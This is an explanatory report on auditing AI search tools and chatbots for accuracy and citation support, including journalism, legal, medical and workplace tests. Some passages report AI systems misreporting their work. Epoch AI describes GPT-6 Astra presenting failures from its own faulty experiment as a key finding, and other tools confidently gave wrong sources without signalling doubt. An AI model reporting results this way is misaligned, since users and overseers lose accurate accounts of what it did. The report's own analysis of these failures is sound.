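Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform for building AI models. Its article about the study promotes the platform and HallOumi, its model for detecting unsupported claims. The test used an improved version, HallOumi++, which Oumi hadn't released, so outsiders couldn't repeat the support check with the same judge. Oumi checked HallOumi's verdicts by hand on only 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Since 3% of 25 is less than one, Oumi presumably counted claims, not overviews.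 The sample is too small to show whether the judge was equally strict with Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. The drop in support is large enough that a few mistakes by the judge wouldn't erase it, but someone with no commercial interest should repeat the test.

### One claim in nine or one in three

Xu and colleagues split Google's AI Overviews into 98,020 small claims and compared them with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine, lacked support, a much lower rate than Oumi's figure of one in three. Petrova (2026) described the study for PsyPost in November, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*.

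Differences in method could account for much of the gap:

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | SimpleQA's obscure factual questions | Trending US searches in 19 categories |
| Date | February 2026 | March and April 2026 |
| Text that could support a claim | The linked passage, page title and address | The text retrieved from the cited page |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11.0% |

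The amount of text is probably an important reason, since a whole page is more likely to support a claim than one passage is. The searches matter too, because a popular news story has far more coverage than an obscure fact. Nobody has applied both methods to the same overviews, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

The lower figure also combines two kinds of failure. The cited page contradicted 4.1% of claims, and the retrieved text didn't address another 7.0%. A grader who counted only contradictions would report an error rate of 4.1% for the same overviews.

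Scoring whole overviews would have the opposite effect. By Xu and colleagues' figures, an overview contains roughly 13 claims on average. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, only 22% of overviews would be fully supported. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, so the true share of fully supported overviews is likely higher. Still, the same data could show both that one claim in nine is unsupported and that most overviews contain an unsupported claim.

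Xu and colleagues agree with Seo and colleagues that support and source quality are largely independent. They also found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page, whereas Aral and colleagues had earlier found the reverse. The earlier study sorted websites into broad categories of credibility, while Xu and colleagues gave each one a numerical score, which can separate a careful news outlet from a careless one in the same category. The searches and dates also differed, so the change in scoring may not be the only reason the results differ.

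### Separating a better model from an easier criterion

Suppose a developer changes its criterion between two releases and reports one score for each model. The reported change has two parts:

reported change = change in the model + change of criterion

- Change in the model = new model under the old criterion − old model under the old criterion
- Change of criterion = new model under the new criterion − new model under the old criterion

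Oumi's figures can serve for a hypothetical example. Imagine that Google had required overviews to be both correct and fully supported in October, then required only correctness in February. Google did not do this, but Oumi's data supply all the scores needed to work out the effect:

| | Correct and fully supported | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2, October | 53.6% | 85% |
| Gemini 3, February | 40.0% | 91% |

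Google would have reported a rise from 53.6% to 91%, a gain of 37.4 points. The change in the model lowered the overviews' score on the original criterion from 53.6% to 40.0%, a loss of 13.6 points, and the switch to an easier criterion raised it from 40.0% to 91%, a gain of 51.0 points.

How much of the 37.4-point rise comes from the better model, and how much from the easier criterion, depends on which criterion is used to compare the models. Under the new criterion, Gemini 2 scored 85% and Gemini 3 scored 91%, so the model improved by 6 points and easing the criterion added the other 31.4. Under the old criterion, the model's improvement is smaller, because dropping the demand for support helped Gemini 3 more than Gemini 2. A developer that wants to be clear should publish both models' scores under both criteria.

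A stricter criterion can hide progress in the same way. If Google had required only correctness in October and required full support as well in February, its score would have fallen from 85% to 40%. The harder criterion would have lowered the score by 51 points, hiding a 6-point gain in correctness.

This calculation requires the new model's score under the old criterion, which release documents may not include. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, has no SimpleQA score.

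### Right once or right every time

A criterion can also become harder by requiring a model to answer each question correctly more than once. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question in a test correctly, and its tries are independent. It scores about 97% if each question gets one try, but about 86% (0.97⁵) if a question counts only when the model gets it right five times in a row.

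The score drops 11 points because the same model has more chances to fail, not because it got worse. The drop would probably be smaller in practice, because real errors aren't independent. A model may fail one question every time and another only occasionally.

In this example, requiring consistent answers makes the criterion stricter and raises the headroom from 3 points to 14. A developer that switched from scoring consistency to scoring single tries could report a gain of 11 points without changing its model.

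Google's AI Overviews can give a right answer and then a wrong one to the same query seconds later, according to an article in the Miami Herald. So Oumi's 91% doesn't show how often a user who repeated a search would get the right answer each time.

### Keeping a standard fixed

The most direct way to keep a standard fixed is to save old answers and score them again. A developer that adopts a new rubric can apply it to last year's answers, and apply last year's rubric to the new ones. This works even after the old model has been withdrawn. To recheck citations, the developer also has to save the text of the cited pages. Seo and colleagues released the cited web addresses and the judge's labels but not the pages, so anyone who rechecks whether the pages support the answers will have to download them again, and some will have changed or disappeared. One model cited the US government's Fifth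 National Climate Assessment at an address that the government had shut down months earlier.

The judge also has to stay the same, or at least the old and new judges both have to score some of the old answers. Hiding an unchanged item among new ones, like the published research idea in the Duke study, can show whether human graders have become more lenient.

If the questions have to change, test makers can keep some of them in both versions. Suppose an old test and a new one each have 100 questions, and 40 of them appear in both:

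| | Whole test | The 40 shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model on the old test | 70% | 50% |
| New model on the new test | 65% | 70% |

The new model did much better on the shared questions even though its overall score was slightly lower, so the rest of the new test must be harder than what it replaced. This comparison is fair only if both tests grade the shared questions the same way. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, for example, share 1,000 questions, but the newer test accepts a range for many numerical answers. Shared questions can also leak into training data, and a model might then do better on them from memory.

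Oumi used a version of this method, comparing Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 only on searches for which it had usable overviews and citations from both rounds. This prevented a change in the mix of questions from looking like a change in the model. But the comparison also left out searches where Google had stopped showing an overview, which could matter if Google had learned to withhold its weakest answers.

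Seo and colleagues propose asking the same 11,200 questions every quarter, with the same criteria, while the web changes. Even within their 15 days of data collection, the share of citations that failed on support dropped from 34.1% in the first half to 30.0% in the second. Only 14% of the citations came from the first half, so the mix of models may explain some of the difference. A quarterly test could run an older model alongside the new ones for as long as its maker kept it available. A change in that model's scores would suggest that the web or the search system had changed.

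Published version histories can let outsiders check how changes in criteria affect scores. A useful entry gives the date, the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and scores for the same answers under both versions. Without those scores, readers can't tell how much the change affected results. Haas and colleagues came close to this with SimpleQA Verified by reporting one model's score after each revision. Artificial Analysis compared old and new scores when it made AA-Omniscience harder.

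However, a fixed standard can become wrong, as an answer key containing the old peanut advice would. The test's makers would have to correct the key. If they then scored the stored answers against both versions, readers could tell how much of any rise in scores came from the correction.

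## Audits that use the standards of journalism, law, medicine and research work

Journalists, lawyers, doctors and researchers who audit AI answers by their own professions' standards still have to choose which rules to apply, and many have left out the rule about trustworthy sources.

### Tracing a quotation

In early 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could find the source of a quotation, a routine job for a newspaper fact-checker. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into every tool, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025).

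The tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 links, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

Some tools linked to syndicated or copied versions of the articles. A copy would pass a check for citation support because it contains the same words. For a news publisher, linking to the copy is still a fault, because the original gets neither the credit nor the visit, and the copy may lack later corrections.

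Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. This made the articles easy to find, but it also biases the comparison in Google's favor, because they left out the excerpts that Google failed on. Some of the publishers also blocked the AI companies' crawlers, so a tool may have been unable to open the article. It should then have declined to answer, but the tools rarely did.

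### What newsrooms count as a significant fault

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, applied a wider standard later that year. Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They examined accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

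According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 45% of the AI answers had a significant issue and 31% had sourcing problems. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed more than half of the faulty answers. If minor issues also count, the share of faulty answers rises from 45% to 81%.

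The journalists' sourcing criterion covered missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, which is close to citation support, but not how trustworthy each outlet was. The test's design partly removed the need to judge outlets, because the assistants were prompted to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible. TREC's question-answering tests had similarly avoided that need by supplying the documents.

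The BBC ran its own smaller test at the end of 2024, in which 51% of the answers had significant issues. In the BBC's part of the 2025 round, 37% did. The criteria changed between the two tests, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the assistants improved by a newsroom's standard. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, and the EBU uses the results to argue for regulation. It was still doing so in July 2026, when Advanced Television quoted the October 2025 figures. The companies have since replaced all the models in that study.

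Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. "Transparency", one of the five criteria in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers whether a chatbot cites "high quality sources", but it also covers admitting uncertainty, acknowledging limits and separating fact from opinion. A single mark for transparency wouldn't show which of these a chatbot had failed on.

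Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods in the more sensitive civic questions. But several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A benchmark could easily miss this fault. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about a benefit from someone in Scotland by citing an official page about England. The page would be real, come from a reliable publisher and support the claim, but the answer would be wrong for that person.

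In another 2026 test, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge such claims. The Tow Center's test had the opposite result, probably because the two tests required different abilities. A search engine is good at matching an excerpt to a page, but it can't easily point out that a question rests on a falsehood.

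An editor expects more than the correction of falsehoods. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but lent conspiracy theories some legitimacy through poor context and judgment.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers were soon selling AI tools that searched their own databases of real cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

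Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. They wrote 202 legal questions and graded each answer on whether it was correct and whether it was "grounded", meaning that its main claims cited valid sources that supported them. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that didn't support the claim.

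This definition includes citing a real case for something it doesn't support and relying on law that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI, for instance, described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which established the test, is a real case, and a link to it would work. In other answers, the tools confused what one side argued with what the court decided.

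By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, did so on 43%. Lexis+ AI gave answers that were both correct and grounded on 65% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool did on 42%. The remaining answers were incomplete, meaning the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without adequate citations.

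LexisNexis replied that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfect answers. On that reading the promise is easy to keep, because a link into the company's own database almost always leads to a real document. Thomson Reuters said it had found about 90% accuracy in internal tests on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Some of the Stanford questions were deliberately difficult, including ones with false premises, so both figures could be right for the questions used. Thomson Reuters also complained, fairly, that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of the Westlaw tool. Magesh and colleagues said the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the first version came out, and the Westlaw tool then did worse than Ask Practical Law AI.

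LexisNexis's claim comes closer to the suspected drift than any benchmark revision does. It used "hallucination" to mean only invented sources, although the word already covered false or unsupported statements too. The tools did badly on the part it left out, as the 17% shows. An earlier, wider standard also existed. LexisNexis has long sold Shepard's, which warns lawyers when a later court has overruled a case, and Westlaw has an equivalent called KeyCite. Both companies therefore knew that a citation can lead to a real case that is no longer good law.

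The evidence is mixed on the remaining mark of drift, a lack of disclosure. The advertisement included the words "linked legal citations", so a careful reader could have seen that the promise was about the links, but a busy lawyer could just as easily have read "100% hallucination-free" as a promise about the whole answer. LexisNexis explained the limit clearly only after researchers had challenged it.

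It also isn't clear that LexisNexis chose the narrower meaning because its tool couldn't meet a wider one. Invented cases had embarrassed lawyers in court, so a seller had good reason to promise protection against them. And the promise was advertising, not a test that LexisNexis had once run more strictly. The error rates are for products from 2024 and are weak evidence about what the companies sell now.

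### Four ways to grade a medical reference

Medical researchers have graded chatbots' references in several ways, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose.

The simplest way to check a citation is to compare its details with PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* describes such a test on orthopedic guidelines, in which 49.34% of the citations were fully correct. A typing error counted the same as a seriously wrong detail. But a perfectly formatted reference to an irrelevant paper passed, because the graders didn't check whether the paper was relevant or supported the claim. The researchers therefore treat 49.34% as an upper bound on how reliable the citations are.

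Graders can also check whether they can find the cited work. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* reports that two reviewers verified all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, but only 3 of 40 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers classed none of Gemini's citations as fabricated, but 34 were general references to guidelines, without enough detail to identify a document. Gemini therefore does terribly if graders count verified citations, but ties with OpenEvidence at zero faults if they count only fabrication. DeepSeek, with 13 fabricated citations out of 39, does badly by either measure.

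*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested models on questions for dentists who specialize in gum disease, and its grading was stricter than a check that each citation exists. A citation earned the top grade only if it existed, was accessible and accurately supported the information. Real citations with small errors or partial support got the middle grade.

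SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, automated the check of whether cited sources support a model's statements. They collected seven models' answers to 800 medical questions and had an LLM compare about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The LLM's verdicts agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement the cited sources didn't support.

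Even GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of its statements unsupported, though roughly half of its answers were fully supported. These rates are dated because OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o several times.

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a newer study in which Shin and colleagues had three models from 2026 search the web and write 270 review articles on cardiology, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were outright fabrications. In 77% of the errors, the PubMed number in the reference was valid but belonged to a different article.

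The figures don't support Yesil Science's claim that this is a shift toward real papers "cited for claims they never actually made". A wrong PubMed number means that the reference and the identifier don't match, but the paper named in the reference might still support the claim. The study does show that a script that tested only whether each PubMed number led to a real paper would miss all of these errors.

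Checking for a match needs no medical knowledge, so software can do it. Shin and colleagues tested a multi-step LLM reference checker on 270 references that experts had already judged. It caught 60 of the 62 problematic ones and wrongly flagged about 3 of the other 208.

None of these audits scored how strong the cited evidence was. A chatbot could support its peanut advice with one doctor's report about one child and earn full marks in every test described here. The omission is surprising in medicine, which has formal systems for rating evidence. Under the widely used GRADE system, evidence from randomized trials starts with a higher rating than evidence from observational studies. Yet doctors have mostly audited chatbots with the same checks that computer scientists use.

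### Measures built from users' complaints

Audits can also base their standards on professionals' complaints. Researchers at Salesforce and Microsoft watched experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology use AI search tools, and listed 16 common failures. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues turned that list into eight measures. They put 303 questions to public search and deep research tools in August 2025. Of the 303, 168 were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels.

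| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 deep research | Perplexity deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers that give only one side | 54.7% | 63.1% |
| Overconfident answers | Debate answers that are one-sided and strongly confident | 15.2% | 5.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 87.5% | 22.5% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites | 0% | 57.5% |
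| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the statements | 87.5% | 5.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations that support their statement | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| Citation thoroughness | Possible correct citations that the answer includes | 87.5% | 9.1% |

Several of these requirements are new. The measure of uncited sources, for example, penalizes a tool for displaying a long list of links that its answer doesn't cite, which makes the answer look well researched. A benchmark that grades only the citations in the text would miss this problem.

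Some of the measures conflict. Suppose a chatbot lists three pages that all say babies can eat peanut from about six months. If it cites all three, thoroughness is 100% but source necessity is 33%, because one page would have been enough. If it cites just one, necessity is still 33% and thoroughness also falls to 33%. The chatbot can score 100% on both only by listing a single page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues didn't measure source reliability, and they say they didn't evaluate whether the answers were right.

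The figures need some caution. For both GPT-5 and a tool from You.com, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, which looks like a mistake in the table because the two measures aren't opposites. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged about six citations, of which 58%, or three or four, were accurate. But they averaged only about seven relevant statements, almost none of which had any support, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge had dismissed as irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. The judge's verdicts on support had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones, which the researchers call moderate.

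The eight measures are more useful than this set of scores. They show that people who use these tools for work notice faults that a test of facts and links misses, such as one-sidedness and padding.

### Work an employer would accept

Epoch AI, the research group that also runs SimpleQA Verified, has tested models on its own staff's work, including designing charts, planning research and writing short articles. It holds the models to the standards it expects of its employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average.

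Hong and colleagues call a score of 65% a failed task. A manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The same output therefore scores 65% if the measure is the share of criteria met and zero if it is the share of tasks done acceptably. The Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, uses the stricter kind of measure. Its headline figure is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

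In one of Epoch AI's examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who only compared the report with the experiment's data would have found the claim supported, but a researcher would reject it because the faulty experiment made the data unreliable.

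In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard for employees. The two newer models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

The gap may come from only a few tasks. If the November round had 11 tasks, as the October one did, a difference of about 60 points on three of them would be enough to produce it. The result also covers only one organization's work, and a law firm or a hospital might rank the models differently. Epoch AI's staff have some personal interest in the result, since they were testing whether a machine could replace them.

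Epoch AI has made this test harder over time. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If the other 11 tasks averaged 65%, adding back one with a score of 100% would raise the average to about 68%.

### How often people fail

People fail these standards too, sometimes by a lot. In a survey published in 2005 by the journalism researcher Scott Maier, people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories in which they appeared. This isn't directly comparable with the broadcasters' figure of 81% for AI answers with any issue, because the broadcasters' journalists also looked for faults such as missing context, while Maier's sources knew only their own part of the story.

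The best data on how often human authors' sources support their claims come from medicine, where a "quotation error" means attributing a claim to a source that doesn't support it. Jergas and Baethge estimated in 2015 that 25.4% of attributions in medical journals were wrong. Their 2025 update, covering 46 studies and about 32,000 attributions, lowered the estimate to 16.9%, and about half of those errors were serious. SourceCheckup's figure for GPT-4o with search was about 30%. By this rough comparison, the model did worse than published authors, but many medical papers would also fail a requirement of full support.

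Invented references used to be much rarer in people's writing. A team led by Topaz searched biomedical papers published since January 2023 and found 4,046 fake citations among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*. The cardiology reviews had a far higher rate, roughly one or two invented references per thousand. But those reviews were raw drafts, whereas Topaz's team examined papers that authors and reviewers had had a chance to correct.

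The figure for published papers is also probably too low. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, the researchers checked only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23% of the total, and a paper that doesn't exist is less likely to have one. Some of the apparent human error in this baseline may also come from chatbots, since the rate of fake citations has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, most sharply after AI writing tools became widespread.

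A better comparison gives people and models the same task and grades them the same way. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI did this with about 200 legal research questions. Lawyers working without AI scored 69% overall, while ChatGPT and three specialized legal tools scored between 74% and 78%. Graders scored the authority of the cited sources separately from accuracy. The legal tools averaged 76% for authority and ChatGPT 70%, although ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal tools. LexisNexis and Westlaw didn't take part, so this study doesn't update the Stanford results.

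A human baseline can justify a lower pass mark. If careful medical authors misrepresent about one source in six, a developer could reasonably argue that a model with the same error rate is good enough for a first draft. Lowering the pass mark for this reason would be honest if the developer announced it. The baseline wouldn't justify calling the model's references "hallucination-free", because misrepresented sources would still be errors even if more of them were acceptable.

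Newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the flawed articles that Maier followed up on in a 2007 study. This weakens an argument that defenders of the professions could also make, that people answer for their mistakes and readers can ask a newspaper for a correction.
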